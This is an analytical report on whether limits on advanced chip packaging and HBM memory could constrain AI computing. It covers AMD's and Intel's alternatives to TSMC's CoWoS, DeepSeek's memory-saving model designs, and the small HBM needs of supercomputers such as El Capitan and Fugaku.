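### AMD's investment in Taiwan

In May 2026, AMD (2026) announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwanese suppliers, partly to build up bridge packaging outside TSMC. It is developing one version of EFB on round wafers with the assembly company ASE and its subsidiary SPIL. It has qualified another version, made on rectangular panels, with the assembler Powertech.

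AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters that the $10 billion was meant to make capacity available from late 2026 through 2029 (Taipei Times, 2026). She also called EFB development "still early" and said AMD would keep using CoWoS and split its orders between the two according to demand. AMD has not said how much of the money is for packaging, or how many wafers or panels its partners will be able to process.

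AMD's announcement links EFB to only one product, its next server processor, Venice, which has no HBM. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that AMD could build its next accelerators without CoWoS. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* points to better evidence from 2021, when AMD used EFB for the MI250X, an accelerator with eight HBM stacks. Bridges outside CoWoS can evidently connect HBM, though each MI250X stack had half as many data lines as an HBM4 stack, and AMD made the MI250X in far smaller numbers than it would need now.

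EFB can also help AI even if it isn't used to package accelerators. Each Venice processor that ASE packages leaves capacity on TSMC's CoWoS lines that AMD could use for accelerators.

The main obstacle is substrate supply. EFB needs no large interposer, but it still needs a high-quality substrate. Borecraft reports that the three Taiwanese suppliers AMD named have sold out, with orders into 2028 and 2029. Borecraft is a small site that drafts its articles with AI assistance, but larger sources also describe a shortage. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials. If many accelerator designers moved to bridge packaging, they would compete for substrates with makers of ordinary server processors.

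### Intel's EMIB-T

Intel is further along with accelerators. The new version of its bridge packaging, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges so that power can reach the dies directly. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported in November that some cloud companies were considering EMIB for their own AI chips because the chips were outgrowing CoWoS. In July, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) described a growing backlog of orders and yields that were meeting targets, and said customers were due to start volume production in 2027.

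Intel gave more detail in a December 4 briefing (Kwon, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's packaging business and used to head SK hynix, said Intel had validated HBM from three memory makers for a package holding nine times the area of the largest die. The first customer has finished its design, and Intel has begun making early batches. The package measures 120 by 120 millimeters, compared with about 80 by 80 for existing ones, so it takes 2.25 times as much substrate.

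Intel named Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft as customers of its foundry business. Microsoft is the clearest example of a packaging customer. Intel (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Microsoft on November 18, and *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) described Microsoft as the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. According to Kwon, Microsoft will use EMIB in its own AI chips.

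Intel has published no monthly capacity for EMIB-T. It plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia, where construction is 99 percent complete. All the yield claims come from Intel, which is trying to sell the service, and early batches often go better than mass production. Still, a company that has finished a chip design for EMIB-T has already spent heavily on the assumption that it will work.

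TSMC has little reason to stop its customers from going to Intel for packaging. On TSMC's July earnings call (TSMC, 2026), chairman C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more processor wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. A limit on CoWoS would strengthen that incentive.

### Assembly companies and panels

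Specialist assembly companies already do part of this work. DIGITIMES forecast global capacity of 1.313 million wafers for CoWoS and similar packaging in 2026. The "similar" category would make up 28 percent of that, or about 368,000 wafers a year (31,000 a month). DIGITIMES listed Nvidia as a customer of the American firm Amkor and Huawei as a customer of China's SJ Semiconductor, so a limit that applied only to TSMC would not affect Huawei.

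Some of the work that TSMC sends out still depends on TSMC, however. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, an analysis from the research firm IDC, found that the overflow had mostly brought ASE work testing wafers and attaching finished assemblies to their substrates. TSMC still does the difficult middle step of joining the dies and HBM to the interposer. Zeng expects ASE to take on the full process later.

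Panels could also add capacity, because large rectangular interposers waste much of a round wafer. At most eight interposers 75 millimeters square fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, but 16 fit on a 310-by-310-millimeter panel, which has only 36 percent more area. TrendForce (2026) reported that TSMC had settled on panels of that size, with pilot production planned for 2027 and mass production for the second half of 2028. Panels tend to warp, so those dates could slip. Powertech's panel packaging for AMD has passed qualification, but neither company has announced a production volume.

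### How quickly the industry could build around a limit

TSMC's own growth shows how fast a determined company can add packaging capacity:

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000, reported |
| 2028 | 260,000, planned |

The first three rows are the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), relaying the Taiwanese site TechNews, gives the figures for 2026 and 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Epoch AI still assumes 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, but in March Zeng had already put TSMC's target at 125,000.

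Capacity has therefore grown about ninefold in three years, faster than some specialists expected. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and thought a shortage unlikely. TSMC is now set to have nearly 50 percent more capacity than DIGITIMES forecast, and packaging is still in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported in late October that TSMC was considering raising prices by up to 20 percent.

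Fast growth alone does not make packaging a weaker point of control than memory, because the three established memory makers can also expand quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity grew about 3.7-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. HBM sales grew 4.5-fold, partly because prices rose, and the supply of 3–5 nanometer wafers grew 2.3-fold.

If the leader had to stop, more companies could expand in advanced packaging than in advanced chipmaking. Packaging wires are about a micron wide, and chip factories could print lines that fine by about 1990, so packaging companies don't need ASML's most advanced machines. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while Wei said a customer needs about five years to adopt a new chipmaking process and bring it to volume production. A designer who changes only the packaging company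 can leave the processor die at TSMC and avoid most of that five-year process.

Suppose governments froze TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Analysts' estimates relayed by Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* put demand in 2027 at 2.7 million wafers, or 225,000 a month:

- Shortfall: 225,000 − 130,000 = 95,000 wafers a month
- Time to build it at the pace TSMC plans for 2027: 95,000 ÷ 70,000 a year ≈ 16 months
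- With about eight months' wait for equipment: roughly two years

Intel, ASE, Amkor and the rest would probably take longer than TSMC, because they have less experience with the largest packages and would need scarce substrates, but they have already started. A limit on CoWoS alone would hold back accelerators for perhaps two to three years, and its effect would shrink throughout that time.

A limit on packaging would cut accelerator production within months, but would then weaken as manufacturers found ways around it. A limit on HBM should last longer, because CXMT, the most likely new supplier, is still years behind. A limit on ASML's machines would be even harder to get around, but slow to take effect.

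### Server processors that use CoWoS

General-purpose processors are moving toward the same kind of packaging as AI chips. Early CoWoS customers included makers of programmable chips and network chips, so AI has not always had a near-monopoly on it. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD will take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents need more ordinary processors to run their software.

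Digital Citizen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Venice would use:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Venice processors | 1.25 million | 6.75 million |
| CoWoS wafers for Venice | 50,000 | 270,000 |
| Total CoWoS demand, wafers | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| Venice's share | 3.6% | 10% |

The figures for both years come to 25 processors per wafer. If governments cut CoWoS by 20 percent in 2027 and every customer lost the same fraction, AMD would lose packaging for 1.35 million Venice processors. If accelerator designers outbid AMD's server business instead, AMD could lose packaging for all 6.75 million after a cut of only 10 percent.

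Nvidia's Vera, the processor that runs alongside its Rubin accelerators, could add to this. Digital Citizen gives a forecast of 5 million Veras in 2027 but no wafer count. If each Vera took as much CoWoS as a Venice, they would need 200,000 wafers, and the two processors together would account for 17 percent of demand. This is only an illustration, since Vera may need less packaging area or a different packaging method.

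These figures probably overstate the harm to general computing, because many of the processors will go into AI data centers. Every Vera that controls a rack of Rubins is part of an AI system, and AMD's AI racks use Venice. No published estimate separates these processors from those that will run websites, banks and company databases.

The other reason is that Venice doesn't strictly need CoWoS. AMD announced EFB for Venice, yet the analysts count the processor as a CoWoS product. AMD may be dividing Venice between TSMC and ASE, as Su's remarks suggest, or the analysts may be counting similar packaging from other companies as CoWoS. The second explanation fits the totals better. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it can process about 2 million wafers that year, so 700,000 of the 2.7 million would have to be processed elsewhere or not made.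 Either way, AMD has another option for Venice, and a processor without HBM may be easier to move than an accelerator.

A government could try to close the loopholes by limiting all packaging with very fine wiring, whoever does it. That would cover EMIB-T and EFB, but also many ordinary products. Intel has shipped more than 150 million units with an earlier form of EMIB or with Foveros, the die-stacking method it uses in laptop processors. DIGITIMES expected Apple's A20 phone processor to adopt a wafer-level packaging method that would compete for some of the same capacity at TSMC.

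A narrower rule could limit only packages that contain HBM. It would cover accelerators packaged by TSMC, Intel, ASE or anyone else, and it would spare Venice, Vera, laptops and phones. It would effectively be a limit on HBM, except that inspectors would count the stacks at the packaging plant instead of the memory factory.

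## DeepSeek's models and other software that needs less memory

A limit on HBM would fix the number of memory stacks, but developers could still get more work out of each stack. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-documented example because it publishes its models and explains their design in detail. For each token of a long conversation, its latest model stores 1/437 as much data in HBM as its first model did. Other developers have saved HBM by serving more conversations at once or by moving data to cheaper memory.

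### The size of the KV cache

Every conversation has its own KV cache, which grows with each token. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It compares each new token with the stored keys to decide which of the stored values to use. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Most recent models use grouped attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. The cache then takes:

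bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, instead compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one list of 512 numbers, and adds 64 numbers that record the token's position. This method is called multi-head latent attention, and its formula has no 2 because the same list serves as both key and value:

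bytes per token = layers × (compressed size + position size) × bytes per number

| Model | Calculation | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 | 516,096 | 51.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 | 70,272 | 7.0 GB |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives exactly the same two figures, 516.096 kilobytes for Llama and 70.272 kilobytes for V3. V3's cache is about a seventh the size of Llama's, even though V3 has 671 billion weights and Llama has 405 billion.

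### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek's 2026 models also merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, in a million-token conversation.

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek put into service in September 2026, goes further by sharing caches between layers. It has 40 layers, and the first two look back only 128 tokens. The design that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) sets out for the others leads to this count:

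- Layers 3 to 20: three shared caches with one entry for every two tokens, or 1.5 entries per token
- Layers 21 to 40: one shared cache with one entry for every token
- Content of an entry: 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus scaling factors = 288 bytes
- Index of an entry: 128 numbers at 4 bits, plus scaling factors = 68 bytes
- Total: 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek gives the same figure, which is 1/79 of V3's cache and 1/580 of Llama's. The B300 in the first section's example had 88 GB free after loading the model's weights. That is enough for one 100,000-token conversation with Llama's cache, 12 with V3's and more than 900 with V4.1-Flash's, including about 3 megabytes per conversation for the 128-token windows.

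Sparse attention reduces how much of the compressed cache the chip has to read. For each new token, V4.1-Flash scores the short index entries and then reads the full content of only 512 entries per layer. At a million tokens, the chip reads about 170 megabytes of index in the four layers that scan everything, and about 10 megabytes more in the rest. If every layer read the full content of its cache, the total would be about 8.4 gigabytes, or 46 times as much. DeepSeek calculates that the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter as a conversation grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

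The smaller cache may reduce quality somewhat. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, about the same as V4-Flash (44.7) but well below the much larger V4-Pro (51.5). V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller cache.

### Fewer bits and sparse experts

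Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space it takes, and 4 bits halves it again. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide for the open-source program vLLM, describes an 8-bit version that fits on a Huawei server with eight 64 GB accelerators. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, from the Chinese software company Alauda, documents tests of a 4-bit version that takes up about 151 GB and runs on eight older Huawei accelerators with 32 GB each. The 8-bit weights alone would take about 284 GB, more than the 256 GB on that machine.

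However, some of the gain from low precision comes from faster arithmetic. InferenceX ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's B200 accelerator in two formats that both use 4 bits per weight. Tokens were 2.45 to 2.74 times cheaper with NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, than with the other. The B200 has circuits that calculate directly in NVFP4.

Sparse expert models save much more arithmetic than memory. Such a model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. But all 671 billion weights have to be stored in memory the chips can read quickly.

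When a chip serves many conversations at once, it also has to read most of the weights. V4.1-Flash has 384 of these selectable experts in each layer and picks six for each token. If the picks were random, a batch of 64 tokens would use nearly two-thirds of the experts, and a batch of 256 would use 98 percent.

Each expert works on only one token in 64. The estimate in the first section, which counted only the reading of weights, was that a B300 needs about 313 simultaneous conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy. With V4.1-Flash's experts, the same calculation gives about 20,000 (313 × 64), which a company can reach only by spreading the model over many accelerators. Sparse experts therefore shift the constraint from arithmetic towards memory.

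Zhao and colleagues report that a program called KTransformers can run the full V3 model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. Most of the model's weights have to be kept in ordinary memory, because no consumer card could hold them all. This setup may be fast enough for one person, but a company with millions of users would need a great many of these servers.

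### Larger batches and cheaper memory

Larger batches generate more tokens each time the weights are read. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, a Tencent study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quadrupled the batch size on the same hardware and generated 2.29 times as many tokens per second. The gain was less than fourfold partly because each conversation has its own cache, which must also be read. The caches also limit the batch size, so shrinking them both reduces the data to be read and allows larger batches.

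Speculative decoding works in a similar way within a single conversation. A small add-on to V4.1-Flash drafts up to five tokens, and the main model checks several of them in one pass. When the drafts are right, the chip produces several tokens each time it reads the weights.

DeepSeek also moves data out of HBM. Many requests to a coding agent repeat the same long history, so DeepSeek keeps each conversation's cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours and loads it when the conversation resumes. This is practical because the caches are small. At 10 GB per second, loading the cache for 98,000 tokens takes about 9 milliseconds for V4.1-Flash and about 0.7 seconds for V3.

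V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, which it keeps in the server's ordinary memory. The model can fetch rows before it needs them because the text alone determines which ones it will use. The tables take up 196 GB, about as much memory as 24 phones with 8 GB each. Many accelerators can share one copy, but saving HBM this way shifts some demand to the memory that other computers use.

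### DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported on December 2 that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was handling substantial customer traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerators. Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Most of the input was already cached, so the short wait is weak evidence of how fast the chips process new text.

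DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it used or, apparently, which version of the Ascend 950. Either version could reach that speed. If the model's 552 billion main weights take 4 bits each, they fill 276 GB. Reading them all 138 times a second requires 38 TB/s, about the bandwidth of 24 of the slower 950PRs or ten 950DTs. Speculative decoding would reduce the number of chips needed. The result shows that Huawei's chips can run a strong model quickly, but without knowing the number of chips and conversations, nobody can work out how much output Huawei gets from each gigabyte of memory.

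Sources also disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* and, unlike Epoch AI, describe its memory as HBM. Huawei's monitoring program labels the memory HBM, but the label could be left over from earlier chips.

DeepSeek's software for these chips is further evidence that the work is serious. On September 30, the company released Ascend versions of six of its main programming tools. V4's technical report describes a program that exchanges data between experts while they calculate. On Nvidia and Huawei hardware, it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that handled the exchange and the calculation separately.

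There is less evidence on training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government's statement that about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips were used to adjust all the weights of a finished DeepSeek model. The 910C has HBM, so this doesn't show whether models can be trained without it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding with inference but still struggling with training.

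A harder test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report based on industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware.

### Training and use

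Training a model takes far more memory per weight than running it. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) counts 16 bytes per weight for training with Adam, a common method for updating weights. Typically, 2 bytes hold the weight, 2 hold its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 hold the optimizer state, which consists of a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes). At 16 bytes each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would need 25.6 terabytes, enough to fill 89 B300s. Running the model in a 4-bit format takes 0.8 terabytes, or three B300s, before counting any caches. DeepSeek mostly uses another method, Muon, which keeps only one running average and so needs about 12 bytes per weight.

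These totals are manageable for pretraining because companies already use thousands of accelerators to get enough arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which together have about 164 terabytes of HBM. At 16 bytes per weight, the data structures for training V3 would take up 10.7 terabytes, or 7 percent of that memory. Much of the rest is available for intermediate results, which developers can also discard and recompute, though this takes more arithmetic.

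Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. Yang and colleagues measured the two stages separately on Nvidia H100s:

- While generating answers, the chips' main arithmetic units were active 10 percent of the time.
- While updating the weights, the units were active 56 percent of the time, and the chips used 26 percent of their memory bandwidth.

The second stage does much the same work as pretraining, so pretraining could probably also lose half its bandwidth without slowing much. Losing half the bandwidth would slow generation much more. Across eight combinations of model, task and hardware, generation took between 32 and 71 percent of the time for each training step. The lowest figure came from a coding task with answers averaging only 70 tokens.

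These measurements give a rough idea of what would happen if every accelerator kept its arithmetic speed but had half the memory bandwidth. The estimates assume that generation slows in proportion and that nothing else slows at all:

| Activity | Time needed with half the bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | About the same |
| Prefill | About the same |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 to 1.7 times as long |
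| Decode | Twice as long |

An HBM limit would still slow decode most, as in the first section's example, but among the stages of making a new model, it would slow reinforcement learning most. The estimates for reinforcement learning may be somewhat high, because some generation time is spent starting many tiny calculations rather than reading memory.

Reinforcement learning is also short of memory because it needs the training data structures and the KV caches on the same machines. *NgramRL* (2026) describes accelerator memory as already full at this stage, which makes it hard to add even a small drafting model for speculative decoding. The servers' ordinary memory is scarce too, so DeepSeek keeps V4.1-Flash's lookup tables in accelerator memory during reinforcement learning, although it can leave them in ordinary memory when serving customers.

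Yang and colleagues' system eases this shortage by keeping the optimizer state in ordinary memory and copying the model to the accelerator a few layers at a time. For a model with 14 billion weights on H100s, training then needs a working area of only 5.4 gigabytes on each chip. Accelerators can generate and train at the same time, and the system processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens per second as the better of two existing arrangements.

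Companies could also use different kinds of accelerators for different work. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) proposes running long conversations on high-bandwidth accelerators and large batches of short ones on cheaper accelerators. If HBM were restricted, companies could reserve what they had for the long reasoning and agent tasks that need it most. An AI company could also move accelerators from serving customers to reinforcement learning, in which case the shortage would affect customers before it affected research.

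### Whether savings defeat a limit on HBM

DeepSeek shrank the cache fourfold in the few months between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash. Reductions like this could make a limit on HBM pointless, depending on what the limit is for.

If the aim is to hold back one country, the memory savings matter less than they first appear to, because its rivals can use them too. DeepSeek's published inference code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia reports that V4-Pro reaches more than 150 tokens per second per user on its GB200 systems. In 8-bit work, the 950PR and the B300 have the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so halving the bytes a model reads per token speeds up both by the same proportion. The savings let China do more with the memory it has, but they don't close much of the gap with its rivals.

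Memory savings also don't necessarily reduce demand for HBM. DeepSeek used part of the memory it saved on the cache to make V4.1-Flash larger. At 4 bits per weight, the new model's main weights take up about 134 GB more than V4-Flash's, while its cache uses about 2,700 fewer bytes per token. A system running it therefore needs less HBM in total only if it holds more than about 50 million tokens of conversation, or roughly 500 conversations as long as the average request on the Ascend system.

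Cheaper tokens can also increase use. In July, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would double its prices at peak hours. In August, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that the company was adding computing capacity. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power to meet its needs. This does not prove that efficiency caused the extra demand, since the models were also improving, but the savings clearly did not leave DeepSeek with spare accelerators.

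Under an absolute cap on the world's supply, extra demand cannot bring forth more HBM. It can only raise prices, while each saving increases what the capped stock produces. The first section's example shows how much. It had a B300 running a model with 200 billion 8-bit weights, and each conversation needed 1 GB of cache:

| Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second |
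|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 88 | 36 ms | 7 ms | 2,400 |
| 0.25 GB | 352 | 36 ms | 28 ms | 9,800 |
| 0.125 GB | 704 | 36 ms | 56 ms | 12,500 |

Shrinking the cache to a quarter of its size quadruples output. If a government had removed three-quarters of these accelerators, this would restore total output to its original level. Halving the cache again adds only 28 percent, because the chip's arithmetic speed then limits output. Further gains would require fewer operations per token, as in models with sparse experts.

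But without the cap, the same software would have quadrupled the output of all the accelerators, so the cap would still remove three-quarters of the AI computing the world would otherwise have. Scarcity would probably push researchers to look harder for ways to save memory, which would make the loss somewhat smaller.

A cap on HBM can therefore keep AI computing well below what it would have been, even while software improves. But the cap cannot hold AI output at a fixed level unless the government keeps tightening it. Even a complete halt to production might not be enough, because better software also speeds up accelerators already in data centers. InferenceX recorded an extreme case in which software changes, without any new HBM, raised the output of AMD's MI355X accelerator running V4-Pro from about 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days. The first version was barely tuned,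 so gains of that size won't continue.

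## Supercomputers, routers and other equipment that use the same parts

Outside AI, the main buyers of HBM are laboratories that run large simulations, makers of long-distance internet routers and makers of programmable chips. Together they probably use only 1 or 2 percent of the supply, so a government could exempt them all without weakening a limit on AI by much. The exemption would be fairly easy to police for routers but hard for supercomputers, because the processors in some of the fastest scientific machines can also train AI models.

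### El Capitan and Fugaku

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, runs simulations for the American nuclear weapons program. Its processor, AMD's MI300A, puts ordinary processor cores, accelerator dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, uses Fujitsu's A64FX, a general-purpose processor with four HBM stacks and no separate accelerator. Both processors use HBM as their only main memory.

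The figures below come from LLNL, RIKEN's *About Fugaku* and Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku*:

| | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 46,080 | 158,976 |
| HBM per processor | 128 GB | 32 GB |
| Bandwidth per processor | 5.3 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Peak 64-bit arithmetic per processor (trillion operations per second) | 61.3 | 3.4 |
| Crossover (operations per byte) | 12 | 3.3 |
| Total HBM | 5.9 million GB | 5.1 million GB |

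LLNL's *Reference Systems* gives El Capitan 44,544 processors, which would lower its total HBM by 3 percent.

### Why simulations run short of bandwidth

A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each. At every time step, the processor updates each box from its own values and its neighbors'. A very simple update adds up one number from each of six neighboring boxes, multiplies that sum and the box's own number by constants, and adds the two results:

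- Arithmetic: 6 additions + 2 multiplications = 8 operations
- Data: 7 numbers read + 1 written, at 8 bytes each = 64 bytes
- 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125 operations per byte

If the neighbors' numbers are still in the small cache on the processor die, the chip has to move only 16 bytes, and the ratio rises to 0.5 operations per byte. This kind of simulation therefore needs even more bandwidth per calculation than a language model decoding a single conversation, which does about two operations per byte. Models of airflow around a car or a shock wave in metal work in much the same way.

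Serving many conversations together eases the shortage of bandwidth for a language model, but running several simulations together only adds more data to read, because each has its own large set of data that changes at every step.

*Early Performance Results on 4th Gen Intel(R) Xeon (R) Scalable Processors* (Shipman, Swaminarayan and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory. Most parts of the laboratory's program xRAGE, which simulates explosions and impacts, do between 0.001 and 0.2 operations per byte. In a typical run, only 6 percent of the processor's instructions were calculations on decimal numbers. Over half were for finding, loading and storing data scattered around memory.

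By the speed formula, one of El Capitan's processors can perform at most 5.3 × 0.2 = 1.06 trillion operations per second at 0.2 operations per byte, or 1.7 percent of its peak. El Capitan's test scores show a similar gap. It reached 1,742 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) on Linpack, which does dense arithmetic, but only 17.41 petaflops, or 1 percent as much, on HPCG, a standard test that resembles these simulations more closely (HotHardware, *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*).

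### How much faster HBM makes them

The best evidence comes from Intel's Xeon Max, because Intel made nearly the same processor with and without HBM. Shipman and colleagues compared early samples of the two in servers with 112 cores each. With HBM, an asteroid-impact simulation ran 1.29 times as fast on a small grid and 2.14 times as fast on a large one. Shock-wave tests in a second program ran 1.47 to 2.16 times as fast.

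*Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (Ibeid, Narayana and colleagues, 2025) tested Xeon Max processors in Aurora, an American supercomputer with both HBM and DDR5 memory. The memory-heavy parts of a cosmology program ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast from HBM as from DDR5. A search through a very large network of connected points ran only about 10 percent faster from HBM. A quantum chemistry program that shared its work with accelerators ran better from DDR5, which responds faster to small requests.

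These gains are much smaller than the roughly fivefold difference in peak bandwidth. Ibeid and colleagues measured 680 GB/s from HBM and 235 GB/s from DDR5 in the mode that Aurora uses, a ratio of 2.9. The processor's cores couldn't keep enough requests in progress to use all the available bandwidth.

Comparisons between different machines show larger gains. Reguly (2023), in *Comparative evaluation of bandwidth-bound applications on the Intel Xeon CPU MAX Series*, found that Xeon Max was 2.0 to 4.3 times as fast as older servers with DDR4. Rastegari, Kovouri and colleagues, at Microsoft, compared a cloud server that has HBM with the company's previous model for scientific work:

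| Program | Work | Speed compared with the previous server | Cost of the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Airflow around a motorbike | 4.8 times | 43% lower |
| Ansys Fluent | Airflow around a racing car | 3.4 times | 19% lower |
| WRF | Weather over the United States | 3.27 times | 16% lower |
| NAMD | Movement of molecules | 2.18 times | 26% higher |

The new server also has 368 cores, compared with 176, so HBM accounts for only part of the speedup. NAMD helps separate the two effects because its speed depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. If its 2.18-fold gain reflects the extra cores, HBM made the weather model about 1.5 times as fast (3.27 ÷ 2.18) and OpenFOAM about 2.2 times as fast. Both figures fit the range that Shipman and colleagues measured.

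The cost column gives an idea of the harm to people who use such servers. If Microsoft could no longer offer HBM and its customers went back to the previous model, the weather job would cost about 19 percent more (1 ÷ 0.84) and the OpenFOAM job about 75 percent more. These figures are based on list prices from a company that wants to sell the new server, and the jobs suit that server. Still, they suggest that engineers and forecasters could keep working on ordinary servers at a higher cost.

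Better software could reduce the speed lost without HBM. Reguly rearranged one fluid simulation so that the processor did more work on data already in its cache. The program then ran 1.84 times as fast with HBM and 2.7 times as fast on an older Intel server with DDR4. This reduced HBM's advantage from about 4.2-fold to 2.9-fold.

Replacing HBM in a machine like El Capitan would be much harder. Its processors have a combined bandwidth of about 244,000 TB/s. Matching that with DDR5-6400 would take 4.8 million channels, or about 400,000 server processors with 12 channels each. At 400 watts each, those processors would draw 160 megawatts, while all of El Capitan draws at most 36. A real replacement could be smaller, because few programs use all the bandwidth. El Capitan could keep running under a limit on new HBM, but the limit would affect the machines that succeed it.

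### The size of an exemption

El Capitan's memory is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) forecast world HBM shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits in 2026. El Capitan's share of that would be:

46,080 processors × 128 GB × 8 bits per byte = 47 million gigabits, or 0.16 percent

This is as much HBM as 20,480 Nvidia B300s have. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, and at that rate it would make 20,480 in about 30 hours.

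In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM consumption to grow by 70 percent in 2026. Together, the two forecasts imply consumption of about 17.6 billion gigabits in 2025, of which El Capitan's memory would be 0.27 percent. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for the 2025 HBM market by that year's consumption gives roughly $16 per gigabyte, or $94 million for El Capitan's memory. If a restriction doubled the price of HBM, a successor with the same amount of memory would cost another $94 million. That is a large increase on El Capitan's cost of about $600 million. A weapons laboratory could probably get the extra money, but a university might not.

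Other users are also small:

| User | HBM | Share of 2026 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 5.9 million GB | 0.16% |
| Fugaku | 5.1 million GB | 0.14% |
| Aurora | 9.5 million GB | 0.25% |
| One million router chips with 8 GB each (an illustration) | 8 million GB | 0.21% |

The three supercomputers took several years to build, but even three such machines every year, plus a million router chips, would use less than 1 percent of the HBM supply. That estimate leaves out smaller supercomputers, company clusters and cloud servers like Microsoft's. If a government reserved 2 percent of current HBM output for buyers outside AI, that would probably cover most of them.

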